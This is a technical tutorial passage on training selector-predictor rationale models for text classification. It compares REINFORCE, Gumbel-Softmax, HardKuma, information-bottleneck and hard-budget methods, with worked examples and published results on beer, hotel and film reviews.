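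Suppose the selector gives "cardboard" a probability of 0.30. To sample, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and keeps the word if the number is below 0.30. If the number is 0.62, the program drops the word. It would still drop the word if the probability were 0.31, so the mask and the loss stay the same and the calculated slope of the loss is zero. In general, the slope of such a binary unit is zero almost everywhere and infinite at the threshold (Bengio, Léonard and Courville, 2013, *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*).

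The expected loss, however, changes smoothly with the probability of selecting each word, because a higher probability means that the word is kept more often. Both usual remedies estimate the slope of the expected loss from one or a few samples.

### REINFORCE

REINFORCE, published by Ronald Williams in 1992, is the method behind the 2016 system. It rests on the fact that the slope of log p is the slope of p divided by p. Writing ∇ for the slope with respect to the selector's parameters,

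∇E[cost] = Σ cost(z) ∇p(z) = Σ p(z) cost(z) ∇log p(z) = E[cost(z) ∇log p(z)],

where the sums run over all masks. The last expression is an average, so sampled masks can estimate it. If the selector computes a score aᵢ for each word and turns it into a probability with the sigmoid function, pᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−aᵢ)), the estimate for one word is very simple. The algorithm is:

1. Sample a mask and compute its cost.
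2. Subtract a baseline b, such as the average of recent costs.
3. For each word, compute gᵢ = (zᵢ − pᵢ) × (cost − b).
4. Lower each score aᵢ in proportion to gᵢ, by back-propagating gᵢ into the selector.
5. Update the predictor by ordinary back-propagation with the same mask.

The baseline leaves the average estimate unchanged, because zᵢ − pᵢ is zero on average. It can greatly reduce the variance, which is how much the estimates differ from sample to sample.

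In the running review, suppose that only "cardboard" and "The" can be selected, each with probability 0.5, so both scores are 0. The label is negative, and the predictor gives it a probability of 0.8 when "cardboard" is present and 0.5 otherwise. Because the label is binary, the prediction loss is −ln p instead of squared error. With the λ values used earlier, each isolated word adds 0.10 in penalties. The four masks are equally likely, and their average loss including penalties, 0.555, is the baseline.

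| Words kept | Prediction loss | Penalty | Cost | g for "cardboard", no baseline | g for "cardboard", with baseline | g for "The", with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.69 | −0.345 | −0.068 | −0.068 |
| "cardboard" | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.32 | +0.160 | −0.118 | +0.118 |
| "The" | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.79 | −0.395 | −0.118 | +0.118 |
| Both | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.42 | +0.210 | −0.068 | −0.068 |
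| Average | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.555 | −0.093 | −0.093 | +0.025 |

A negative g raises the word's probability. The averages equal the true slopes, and they correctly raise the probability of "cardboard" and lower that of "The". Without a baseline, though, drawing the best mask, which selects only "cardboard", gives +0.160 and makes "cardboard" less likely. Because every cost is positive, the method lowers the probability of whatever it has just selected and relies on lowering the probability of bad selections more.

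Suppose the program draws "cardboard" alone and uses the baseline. With a step size of 1, the score for "cardboard" rises to 0.118 and its probability rises from 0.50 to 0.53, while the probability of "The" falls to 0.47. The predictor learns from the same draw. If the step acts directly on the predictor's score for this extract, its probability for the negative label rises from 0.80 to 0.83.

If the program had drawn both words, "The" would also have become more likely. The cost was below average because of "cardboard", but REINFORCE has one number for the whole mask and credits every selected word with it. This misplaced credit increases with the number of selected words. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2016) notes that the variance grows in proportion to the number of sampled values, which is a serious problem for a review of 145 words. *Rao-Blackwellizing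 the Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator* (2020) calls the variance prohibitive unless researchers take careful steps to reduce it. Lei and colleagues averaged over a few masks per review and mentioned further variance reduction as a possible improvement.

One practical advantage of REINFORCE is that the predictor can be any classifier, because the method needs only the value of the objective. Lei and colleagues suggest that the predictor could even be a boosting classifier, which combines many simple rules and has no gradients to pass back.

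### Straight-through Gumbel-Softmax

Jang and his co-authors took a different route, and most recent systems follow it. The sampling noise enters as a separate input, so that the mask becomes a fixed function of the score and the noise. A smooth approximation then stands in for that function when the program calculates slopes. For a choice between keeping and dropping a word, the procedure is:

1. Draw a random number εᵢ for each word, as the difference between two draws from the Gumbel distribution.
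2. Compute a soft value sᵢ = sigmoid((aᵢ + εᵢ) / τ), where τ is a positive number called the temperature.
3. Set zᵢ = 1 if sᵢ is above one half, and 0 otherwise. This keeps the word with probability exactly pᵢ.
4. Give the predictor the words selected by the hard mask z, and compute the cost.
5. Back-propagate the cost to z, then treat the slope with respect to zᵢ as if it were the slope with respect to sᵢ, and continue into the selector.

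Step 5 is the "straight-through" part. The rounding in step 3 has no useful slope, so the program uses a slope of 1 instead. Rounding produces a hard mask, which keeps dropped words out of the predictor's input from the start of training. Without it, the predictor would receive words at partial strength during training, and a word with sᵢ = 0.1 could still influence the label.

Each word also gets its own slope. If the predictor's output depends on "cardboard" but not on "The", changing the mask value for "The" barely affects the loss, apart from the penalty. The two words then receive different corrections even when the mask keeps both.

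Step 5 multiplies the predictor's slope by sᵢ(1 − sᵢ)/τ, a factor that depends on the temperature τ. The table gives this factor for a word with score 0 under three draws of the noise, all of which keep the word.

| Temperature | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.4 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.048 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.240 | 0.105 |
| 0.1 | 2.350 | 0.177 | 0.000 |

If back-propagation produces a slope of −0.40 for "cardboard", including the penalty, the middle entry gives an estimate of −0.40 × 0.240 = −0.096. At a temperature of 5, all three draws produce nearly the same small correction. At 0.1, most draws produce almost no correction and a few produce a very large one, so the variance is high. But the soft values are then close to 0 or 1 and resemble the mask the predictor received.

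The usual compromise is to start with a high temperature and lower it during training. Jang and his co-authors used τ = max(0.5, e^(−rt)) at training step t, with r set to 0.0001 or 0.00001. With r = 0.0001, the temperature reaches its minimum of 0.5 after about 6,900 steps. Dai and Goebel lowered it exponentially from 5 to 0.1 over the whole of training, so it fell below 1 after about two fifths of the steps.

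Cooling does not remove all of the bias, the error that remains when you average over many samples. The true effect of a word is the difference in loss between keeping it and dropping it. The straight-through method estimates this difference by taking the slope of the loss at the sampled mask and extrapolating along a straight line. In *Beyond ReinMax*, Wang and Bui (2026) describe the basic straight-through estimator as a first-order approximation, which would be exact if the loss changed linearly with the mask. But if the predictor is already certain of the negative label when it reads "cardboard", weakening the word by 1% barely changes the loss. The slope is then close to zero, even though deleting the word would ruin the prediction.

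Researchers have mostly compared the two methods on images. In one test by Jang and his co-authors, networks with binary units completed the lower half of a handwritten digit, and the loss was 72.0 with REINFORCE and 59.3 with straight-through Gumbel-Softmax. In another test, on generating digits, the losses were nearly equal, at 112.2 and 111.5. Bengio and colleagues tested binary units that switch parts of a digit classifier on and off, which is similar to what a selector does. The error rate was 1.89% with REINFORCE and 1.39% with a simpler straight-through method, and the REINFORCE units needed a learning rate 100 times smaller than the rest of the network. The straight-through approach did better in all three tests, but these results don't establish how much it helps with text.

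Wang and Bui report that ReinMax, a newer estimator, has less bias than the basic straight-through method, but its estimates varied more in their test, with a standard deviation of 7.4 compared with 2.7. Their test was also on image generation, so builders have no strong reason yet to replace the standard method.

### The 2016 beer experiment

Lei and colleagues used about 1.5 million beer reviews with ratings from 0 to 5 stars, often in fractions, which they rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Their system therefore predicted a rating rather than a positive or negative label. The ratings for different aspects had an average correlation of 63.5%. To make the decorrelated version, they fitted a linear model that predicted each aspect's rating from the other ratings and kept the reviews it predicted worst, which left 80,000 to 90,000 reviews per aspect. They dropped taste, which still had a correlation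 of more than 50% with the overall rating.

The test set had 994 reviews in which people had marked the sentences about each aspect. Precision was the share of selected words that fell inside the sentences marked for the relevant aspect. One baseline, a linear support vector machine, selected the single words and word pairs with the highest weights. The other, a neural network with attention, selected the words with the highest attention weights. All the methods selected about the same share of the text.

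| Method | Appearance: precision (selected) | Aroma: precision (selected) | Palate: precision (selected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 38.3% (13%) | 21.6% (7%) | 24.9% (7%) |
| Attention | 80.6% (13%) | 88.4% (7%) | 65.3% (7%) |
| Selector, independent draws | 94.8% (13%) | 93.8% (7%) | 79.3% (7%) |
| Selector, recurrent | 96.3% (14%) | 95.1% (7%) | 80.2% (7%) |

Both selectors beat the attention baseline by at least five percentage points on every aspect. The recurrent selector learned faster but ended only slightly ahead of the simpler one. Although REINFORCE is noisy, it also worked when Bastings, Aziz and Titov rebuilt the system. They measured 94.8%, 95.1% and 80.5%, with the same shares of text selected.

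The scoring was generous, however. Because whole sentences were marked, even the "of" in "Smells of wet cardboard" would count as correct. The figures show that the selector could find where a reviewer discusses the aroma, but they are weaker evidence that it chose the informative words. Lei and colleagues also gave no recall figures for the beer reviews.

A separate experiment measured the accuracy of the ratings, using a system trained on 220,000 reviews to predict all the aspects together. The best network that used the full text had a mean squared error of 0.0087, which means a typical prediction was off by roughly half a star. The system with rationales came close to that accuracy while using only a small part of each review.

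### How later papers changed the set-up

Bastings, Aziz and Titov kept the ratings, the squared error and the type of network from the 2016 work, so their figures can be compared with those from 2016, unlike most later figures. For example, *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* (2018) had already replaced REINFORCE with the Gumbel method, for faster and more stable training, and used different networks and roughly 35,000 reviews per aspect.

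By the time Liu, Wang and colleagues published *FR* (2022), labels were positive or negative and cross-entropy had replaced squared error. The length penalty now depended on how far the share of words selected was from a target, instead of growing with every word selected. *FR*'s main score was F1 instead of precision. Dai and Goebel also replaced the networks with pretrained transformers and judged them by accuracy alone.

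The standard system that Liu, Niu and colleagues trained on the balanced appearance reviews followed the 2016 design, but its precision was about 70%, compared with about 95% in 2016. The data, labels, networks and sampling method had all changed, so the drop can't be attributed to any one of them. A new method that reaches 85% on the later task has improved on its own baseline, even though its precision is lower than the 2016 figure.

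### Learning from each other's mistakes

In the worked update, the program happened to draw "cardboard". If it had first drawn "The" alone, the predictor would have learned from a single uninformative word paired with a negative label. With the same step size as before, its probability for the negative label would have risen from 0.50 to 0.62, and the loss for selecting "The" would have fallen from 0.79 to 0.57. Training would then have discouraged the selector less from choosing that word.

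If the selector picks "The" equally often in positive and negative reviews, the predictor's steps cancel out. If by chance it picks "The" more often in negative reviews, the word becomes a usable sign of a negative label, and the next update makes the selector more likely to pick it in negative reviews. Liu, Wang and colleagues give a real example, in which a system correctly labelled a beer's aroma negative from a single hyphen rather than from the review's complaint of "stale cereal grains".

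Dai and Goebel call training the two together a chicken-and-egg problem, since the selector needs a competent predictor to learn which words matter, and the predictor needs sensible selections to become competent. The two are interlocked when they settle on a poor choice that neither can improve alone.

The predictor also tends to learn faster than the selector. One likely reason is that it gets an exact gradient for every extract it receives, while the selector gets only an estimate. Liu, Wang and colleagues varied the two learning rates and found that rationales usually improved when the predictor learned more slowly than the selector, with the best results at about a fifth of the selector's rate. Slowing the predictor gives the selector more time to try other words before its early choices become fixed. However, finding the right ratio takes careful tuning, and a slow predictor still learns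 only from the extracts the selector gives it.

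## Setting the length and shape of a rationale by regularisation

Since the cooperative game does not keep a selection short by itself, the length and shape of a rationale have to come from the regulariser. Most recent systems use some version of the penalty that Zhao and colleagues write as

penalty = λ₁ |share of words selected − s| + λ₂ Σ |zᵢ − zᵢ₋₁|,

where s is the target sparsity and the builder chooses the weights λ₁ and λ₂. The sum counts how often the mask switches between 0 and 1.

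The masks 0 1 1 0 1 and 0 1 1 1 0 both select three words out of five, so with a target of 60% neither incurs a length penalty. The first switches between 0 and 1 three times and the second twice. With λ₂ = 0.05, their switching penalties are 0.15 and 0.10, so regularisation favours the unbroken phrase by only 0.05.

### Four ways to penalise length

The length term has changed over the years. Lei and colleagues charged for every selected word. Jain and colleagues, and Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, charged only for the part of a selection that exceeds a target. Zhao and colleagues' formula also charges for selections that are too short, and so does the squared gap that Dai and Goebel use. For a text of 100 words with a target of 15, the terms have these values before weighting:

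| Words selected | Every word | Share above target | Distance from target share | Squared distance in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.10 | 100 |
| 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 25 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 100 |
| 40 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 625 |

A weight that works with one version won't work with another, since the same selection of 25 words gets a penalty of 0.10 in one and 100 in the other. The version that penalises only selections above the target also tends to select too little. Paranjape and colleagues found that the average selection was 11% on a reading-comprehension task with a target of 25%, and 4% on a set of yes/no questions with a target of 20%. One likely reason is that sampled masks vary in length, so penalising only the long ones pulls the average below the target.

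### Why a stronger continuity penalty selects everything or nothing

Raising λ₂ penalises scattered selections more heavily, but Brinner and Zarrieß report that it soon produces masks that select every word or none. Such masks have a continuity penalty of zero because they never switch between selecting and skipping words.

A selector that has not yet learned to tell words apart selects each one with about the same probability p. If it draws neighbouring words independently, the chance of a switch between them is 2p(1 − p), which is 0.50 at p = 0.5, 0.42 at p = 0.3 or 0.7, and 0 at p = 0 or 1. Such a selector can lower its continuity penalty by moving all the probabilities together towards 0 or 1, without learning anything about the text.

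The length penalty and the prediction loss work against this, but their strength varies during training. Suppose a 126-word review has 19 relevant words in three separate passages, the labels are balanced, and the target length is 15% of the review. Let λ₁ be 1 and λ₂ be 0.05. At the start, the predictor can only guess, so its loss is 0.69 for any selection. Later, its loss falls to 0.20 on the relevant passages and 0.15 on the whole review.

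| Selection | Length penalty | Continuity penalty | Total cost at the start | Total cost later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three relevant passages | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| No words | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Every word | 0.85 | 0.00 | 1.54 | 1.00 |

With these weights, selecting the relevant passages gives the lowest total loss once the predictor is trained, but selecting nothing gives the lowest at the start. If the selector settles on the empty selection early, the predictor has no text to learn from, and training never reaches the stage where the relevant passages have the lowest loss. Lowering λ₂ to 0.02 would give the relevant passages the lowest loss from the start, but it would also reduce the loss for scattered words. Lowering λ₁ to 0.2 would lead the selector to choose the whole review, because the total loss for doing so would later be only 0.32. The safe range of weights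 also depends on how many passages discuss the aspect, which varies between reviews.

Brinner and Zarrieß attribute the collapse to REINFORCE, whose weak training signal is easily overpowered by strong regularisation. That is probably part of the cause, but better gradients do not fully prevent the problem. *SPECTRA* (Guerreiro and Martins, 2021) compared two attention layers, sparsemax and fusedmax. Both give many words a weight of exactly zero and have exact gradients, so they need no sampling, but only fusedmax includes a continuity penalty. On film review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the average share of words kept ranged over five random seeds from 13% to 23% with sparsemax and from 14% to 100% with fusedmax. Neither layer controls length, so the continuity penalty is the most likely reason for the difference.

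If the penalty is too weak, a system can find many of the right words without joining them into the passages that people marked. On the movie-review collection, Brinner and Zarrieß let each system select as many words as the annotators had highlighted. The two-player game reached a word-level F1 of 0.508, close to the 0.544 of their own model, which smooths the mask through its formula instead of a penalty. But the game scored only 0.066 for overlap with whole passages, compared with 0.195 for their model.

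### HardKuma: choosing the share instead of the weight

When Bastings, Aziz and Titov rebuilt the 2016 system for *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, they tried penalty weights of 0.0002, 0.0003 and 0.0004 for each selected word, and twice that weight for each switch between selected and unselected words. A user can't tell from these weights what share of the text the system will select. The paper's own method lets the user specify the share and finds the weight during training.

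For this they needed a way of drawing masks that would let them calculate the expected length exactly. They used the Kumaraswamy distribution, a distribution over the numbers between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two positive parameters, a and b. They call their version HardKuma, and it produces a mask value for each word as follows:

1. The selector computes a and b for the word.
2. The program draws u evenly between 0 and 1 and computes k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a), which follows the Kumaraswamy distribution.
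3. It stretches the result to t = l + (r − l)k, where l is slightly below 0 and r slightly above 1.
4. It sets z to 0 if t is negative, to 1 if t is above 1, and to t otherwise.

When a = b = 1, k equals u. If l = −0.1 and r = 1.1, a draw of u = 0.05 gives t = −0.04, so the program drops the word. A draw of 0.95 gives t = 1.04 and keeps the word in full, while a draw of 0.5 gives it half weight. Between 0 and 1, z changes smoothly with a and b, so back-propagation works without REINFORCE or a straight-through estimator.

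The chance of dropping a word has a closed form:

P(z = 0) = F(−l / (r − l)), where F(k) = 1 − (1 − kᵃ)ᵇ.

Here −l / (r − l) is 0.1/1.2, or 0.083. With a = b = 1, F(0.083) is also 0.083, which leaves a 0.917 chance that the word is kept at least in part. With a = 0.5 and b = 2, the square root of 0.083 is 0.289, so the chance is (1 − 0.289)², or 0.506.

| a, b | Dropped | Kept in part | Kept in full | Kept at least in part |
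|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.083 | 0.833 | 0.083 | 0.917 |
| 0.5, 2 | 0.494 | 0.504 | 0.002 | 0.506 |
| 0.1, 0.1 | 0.140 | 0.238 | 0.622 | 0.860 |

The expected number of selected words is the sum of the last column over all the words in the text. For a text made up of the first two words in the table, this is 0.917 + 0.506 = 1.42 words. For a review of 145 words, the program adds 145 such terms instead of considering all 2¹⁴⁵ possible patterns of kept and dropped words. To get the expected number of switches, it adds up the chance that exactly one word is dropped in each pair of neighbouring words. For the same two words, this chance is 0.083 × 0.506 + 0.917 × 0.494 = 0.495. Both formulas assume that the selector draws each word independently, given the text.

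The expected length R can then be held at a target r by a Lagrangian, which turns the weight λ into a third thing to be learned:

maximise over λ, minimise over both networks: prediction loss + λ(R − r).

If the selector is expected to keep 25% of the words and the target is 10%, the expected share minus the target is positive, so the weight λ rises with each step and penalises long selections more heavily. When the expected share falls to 8%, the difference is negative and λ starts to fall. λ stops changing only when the expected share equals the target. The expected number of switches can have its own target and weight, but in the beer experiments Bastings, Aziz and Titov still picked the continuity weight by hand from four values.

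In those experiments, HardKuma selected 13% of the words for appearance and 7% each for aroma and palate, as specified. Its precision was 98.1%, 96.8% and 89.8% respectively. It clearly improved on the rebuilt 2016 system only for palate, by about nine percentage points. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which has five classes from very negative to very positive, HardKuma reached 45.8% test accuracy when it selected about 40% of the text. The 2016 method reached 42.2%, and a classifier given the full text reached 47.4%. When HardKuma and the 2016 method each selected about a quarter of the words, HardKuma dropped relatively more of the words that annotators had rated neutral.

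The Lagrangian does not work with every kind of mask. When Bastings, Aziz and Titov tried it with the yes-or-no masks of the 2016 system, training became unstable and the model sometimes selected every word. It can fail even with HardKuma. Guerreiro and Martins tuned the method carefully on beer reviews, but the average share of words selected still ranged from 0% to 17% across five seeds. They also had to train for the full number of passes through the data, because with early stopping they often ended up with a model that selected almost the whole text.

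### The information bottleneck

Paranjape and colleagues derive their length control from a principle called the information bottleneck. A good rationale Z should contain as little information as possible about the text X and as much as possible about the label Y:

minimise β I(X; Z) − I(Z; Y),

where β sets the balance between the two. The prediction loss takes care of I(Z; Y), as in other cooperative systems. I(X; Z) is harder, because calculating it would require knowing how often each rationale occurs across all texts. Paranjape and colleagues replace those unknown frequencies with a fixed prior, in which every sentence has the same small probability π of being kept, whatever it says. This gives an upper bound on I(X; Z), and the training loss becomes

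prediction loss + β Σⱼ KL(pⱼ ‖ π),

where pⱼ is the selector's probability of keeping sentence j and

KL(p ‖ π) = p ln(p/π) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − π)).

For p = 0.5 and π = 0.2, this is 0.5 ln 2.5 + 0.5 ln 0.625 = 0.458 − 0.235 = 0.223 nats. (A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) Other probabilities cost the following with the same prior:

| p | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
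|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty (nats) | 0.223 | 0.000 | 0.028 | 0.223 | 1.609 |

The bottleneck's penalty is small when a selector's probabilities are close to the prior and grows as they approach 0 or 1. For a review of ten sentences, a selector that is certain to keep two and drop the other eight has a penalty of 2 × 1.609 + 8 × 0.223 = 5.0 nats. A selector that gives every sentence the prior probability of 0.2 has no penalty, although it also keeps two sentences on average. A penalty on the expected number of sentences would be the same for both. The bottleneck penalises the first selector more because that selector's mask depends on the text.

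This creates some tension with the purpose of a rationale. The prediction loss for a balanced binary label can fall by at most 0.69 nats from guessing. With β = 1, the value Paranjape and colleagues used, complete certainty about ten sentences would therefore add more to the regularisation penalty than it could take off the prediction loss. They found that results were not very sensitive to β. Certainty is also unnecessary at test time, because they rank the sentences by probability and keep the top π per cent. Giving the best sentence a probability of 0.3 and the rest 0.2 is enough to rank it first.

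They acknowledge a gap in the derivation: the exact bound includes the information in the selected sentences themselves, which they treat as a constant and drop. The remaining term measures only how far the mask departs from the prior, and a mask that always keeps everything is also independent of the text. The low fixed value of π rules this out. When they let training choose the target too, a baseline penalised for exceeding the target kept 99% of the sentences in film reviews. The bottleneck version kept 45%, but only after they restored the dropped term with a hand-set weight.

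A fixed prior controls rationale length accurately. On the reading-comprehension task where the baseline selected 11% instead of 25%, the bottleneck selected 26%. Paranjape and colleagues also compared the methods on film and beer reviews, using BERT, an early pretrained transformer. At test time, every system except the one given the full text kept 40% of the sentences in a film review and 20% in a beer review. The beer labels are ratings for appearance, so those results are measured by error, and lower is better.

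| Training | Film: F1 for labels | Film: F1 with highlights | Beer: squared error | Beer: F1 with highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No length term | 78.2 | 24.6 | 0.018 | 48.2 |
| Penalty on every sentence | 78.6 | 23.5 | 0.017 | 28.6 |
| Penalty above the target | 81.8 | 22.8 | 0.018 | 49.3 |
| Information bottleneck | 84.0 | 27.5 | 0.016 | 53.1 |
| Full text | 91.0 | 35.1 | 0.015 | 38.4 |

The bottleneck beats the other short selections in every column, but on film reviews none of the trained systems did better than chance. Treating a whole film review as the rationale gives an F1 of 35.1, which implies that people highlighted about 21% of the words, so a random 40% of the text would score about 28. On beer reviews, the same estimate for a random selection is about 22, far below the bottleneck's 53.1.

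The comparison also depends on human highlights more than it appears to. Paranjape and colleagues chose the settings whose rationales agreed best with the highlights, and for beer they had to do this on the test reviews because only those had highlights. Someone without highlighted texts could not tune the system this way.

### Hard budgets

A penalty makes long selections expensive, whereas a budget makes them impossible. Guerreiro and Martins give each word a score sᵢ and look for the mask with the highest total

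Σ sᵢzᵢ + Σ r zᵢzᵢ₊₁, subject to Σ zᵢ ≤ B,

where B is the largest number of words allowed and r is a reward for each pair of neighbouring words that are both selected. Take five words with scores 0.1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.5, and a budget of three. Without the reward, the mask 0 1 1 0 1 wins with 2.2, ahead of 0 1 1 1 0 with 2.1. If r is 0.2, the unbroken phrase earns the reward twice and the broken one only once, so 0 1 1 1 0 wins by 2.5 to 2.4.

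With a much larger r, the system would still select three neighbouring words. A stronger preference for unbroken text no longer leads it to select everything, because the budget prevents that, or nothing, because an empty mask earns no reward.

The program can find the best mask without trying every one. It goes through the text word by word and, for each number of words kept so far, records the best total with the current word kept and the best total with it dropped. A 145-word review with a budget of 14 words needs about 4,000 entries.

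Choosing the mask with the highest total score would block the gradient, as sampling does, because small changes in the scores usually don't change which mask is chosen. Guerreiro and Martins therefore let each mask value zᵢ lie between 0 and 1 and subtract ½ Σ zᵢ² from the total. For a single word with no budget, the best mask value is then the word's score, cut off at 0 and 1, so scores of −0.1, 0.3 and 1.4 give mask values of 0, 0.3 and 1. The calculation involves no random draws, and its gradients are exact.

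With a budget, two words can each be partly selected and share one place. Suppose their scores are 0.9 and 0.8, the budget is one word, and there is no reward for selecting neighbouring words. The program first divides the scores by a temperature. At a temperature of 0.2, the scores become 4.5 and 4.0, and the best mask values are 0.75 and 0.25. At 0.001, the higher-scoring word gets 1 and the other gets 0. Guerreiro and Martins trained with temperatures between 0.05 and 0.2 and tested at 0.001, so the masks were softer in training than in testing.

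They compared the method with earlier ones on recurrent networks, with a length budget of 10% for beer appearance and 15% for hotel location. The table gives averages over five seeds, with the lowest and highest in brackets. For the REINFORCE and Gumbel-Softmax versions of the 2016 system, which often selected every word or none, they imposed the length at test time by taking the highest-scoring words.

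| Method | Hotel: F1 for labels | Hotel: F1 with highlights | Beer: F1 with highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 0.66 (0.62–0.69) | 0.16 (0.12–0.30) | 0.19 (0.13–0.30) |
| Gumbel-Softmax | 0.83 (0.73–0.92) | 0.36 (0.27–0.48) | 0.27 (0.14–0.39) |
| HardKuma | 0.90 (0.88–0.92) | 0.52 (0.37–0.57) | 0.37 (0.00–0.90) |
| Hard budget (SPECTRA) | 0.91 (0.90–0.92) | 0.37 (0.34–0.40) | 0.61 (0.56–0.68) |

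Results with the hard budget varied least between seeds in every column. HardKuma's best run on beer reviews scored 0.90, much better than any run with a hard budget, but its worst run selected no words. Someone who can train five systems and check them against highlighted reviews might prefer HardKuma, but someone who can train only one would be safer with the hard budget.

Differences in rationale length explain part of these results. On hotel reviews, HardKuma selected 9% of the words on average, close to the 10% that people highlighted. If the other system used its whole budget of 15%, then judging by the F1 scores, both found roughly half of the highlighted words, and the other system scored lower mostly because it selected more words. The annotators also marked whole sentences, which favours methods that tend to select unbroken text over those that pick single words.

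The hard budget's exact calculation makes training slower than with HardKuma. One pass through the IMDB training data took 600 seconds with the hard budget and 120 with HardKuma, but the gap was smaller on the beer reviews, at 85 seconds and 75.

### When a word is partly selected

HardKuma can produce fractional mask values even after training. At test time, Bastings, Aziz and Titov drop each word, keep it in full or keep it in part, whichever is most likely. To keep a word in part, they multiply its vector by the mean of its Kumaraswamy distribution. The word with a = b = 1 is most likely to be kept in part, so its vector is multiplied by 1/2. The word with a = 0.5 and b = 2 is also kept in part, with its vector multiplied by 1/6, although it was almost as likely to be dropped.

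Dropped words still cannot affect the label, provided that their mask values are exactly 0. An ordinary sigmoid function never quite reaches 0, so a mask made with one loses this guarantee. A word with a value of 0.01 may look dropped on the screen, but the predictor still receives a scaled-down copy of its vector and can learn to amplify it. To show accurately what the predictor used, a system has to display every word with a value above 0 as part of the rationale. Bastings, Aziz and Titov count selected words this way when they measure precision.

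Even then, a reader may misunderstand the fractions. A word at 0.2 may have more than a fifth of the influence of a word at 1, because the predictor may respond strongly to a weak vector. The fractions can also carry information. A selector could pass on the same full stop at 0.3 for negative reviews and at 0.6 for positive ones, and the predictor could learn to tell the reviews apart by a difference that is invisible to a reader who sees only a highlighted full stop.

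Paranjape and colleagues keep or drop whole sentences at test time. In training, however, their masks lie strictly between 0 and 1, so the predictor learns from texts in which every sentence is present to some degree. The rounded masks that Dai and Goebel use keep dropped words out in training as well, but they bias the gradient. A builder who prefers fractional masks can check how much the fractions matter by setting every value above 0 to 1 and counting how many predicted labels change. If many do, the predictor was relying on the size of the mask values as well as on which words were kept.

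### Neat selections of the wrong words

Regularisers do not use the label, so they cannot favour "Smells of wet cardboard" over "Pours a clear gold" in the invented beer review. Both are unbroken four-word phrases. The usual continuity penalty is even lower for the phrase about colour, because a phrase at the start of a text needs only one switch and a phrase in the middle needs two. Only the prediction loss can favour the phrase about smell, and that loss comes from a predictor trained on the selector's own choices.

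More accurate gradients show more precisely which words would help the current predictor, even if that predictor relies on a bad clue. If it has learned to assign a negative aroma label whenever it receives "gold", an exact gradient leads the selector to "gold" more reliably than a noisy one would. Stable training still makes results easier to repeat and failures easier to trace, but even if five runs agree, they may all rely on the same bad clue.

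High accuracy at a small budget doesn't show that a rationale is informative. In a single run on IMDB reviews, Guerreiro and Martins reached an F1 of 0.891 with both 2% and 20% of the words, compared with 0.90 for the full text. A few words such as "awful" may be enough to classify most film reviews, but the same score could also come from words that mean nothing to a reader, and IMDB has no highlights to compare them with. Zhao and colleagues, who use the standard length and continuity terms, report that systems trained with such terms still settle on uninformative rationales while predicting the right labels.

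## When selector and predictor settle on uninformative words

In *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) introduced the term "interlocking" for the problem in which neither player can improve a poor choice alone. They traced it to the shape of the training loss. Later papers often call the result "degeneration" or "mode collapse".

### Why a bad pairing can be stable

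Suppose a selector trained on aroma labels can pass on either the phrase about the beer's smell or one punctuation mark, usually a full stop if the review is negative and a comma if it is positive. The predictor can be fitted to either kind of extract. The table gives invented average losses in nats, where 0.69 is the loss from guessing.

| Selector picks | Predictor fitted to smell phrases | Predictor fitted to punctuation |
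|---|---|---|
| Smell phrases | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Punctuation | 0.69 | 0.35 |

The best pairing is at the top left. But if training reaches the bottom right, switching only the selector to smell phrases would raise the loss from 0.35 to 0.69, because the predictor has never trained on them. Switching only the predictor would raise it by the same amount. These two pairings are the game's Nash equilibria, meaning that neither player can gain by switching alone.

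A gradual switch doesn't necessarily help. Let π be the share of reviews in which the selector picks the smell phrase, and suppose that the predictor can only be one of the two in the table. With the better of the two predictors at each value of π, the loss is:

| π | 0 | 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

As the selector shifts from picking punctuation to picking smell phrases, the loss rises until it picks smell phrases in 41% of reviews. Below that share, gradient descent would push the selector back to punctuation.

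Yu, Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this. Write L*(π) for the loss once the predictor has adapted as well as it can to the selection policy π. For any two policies π₁ and π₂, and any share β between 0 and 1,

L*(βπ₁ + (1 − β)π₂) ≥ βL*(π₁) + (1 − β)L*(π₂).

With a fixed predictor, the loss on a mixture of two selector policies is the weighted average of the losses on each. One predictor that has to handle the mixture can't do better than two predictors that each specialise in one policy, so mixing never lowers the loss below the weighted average of the specialists' losses. The loss is therefore concave in the selector's policy, and its minima lie at the extremes, where the selector always does the same thing.

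The theorem allows the loss to rise between the two ends but does not guarantee that it will. A flexible predictor could learn to use both kinds of extract, since a phrase about cardboard looks nothing like a comma. At π = 0.2 its loss would be 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.32, which is below 0.35, and the loss would keep falling as π increased. The theorem's inequality would then hold with equality. Such a system could still get stuck, because the predictor can only guess when the selector first picks a smell phrase, and training then discourages the selector from picking another. The system escapes only if the selector keeps picking smell phrases long enough for the predictor to learn to use them.

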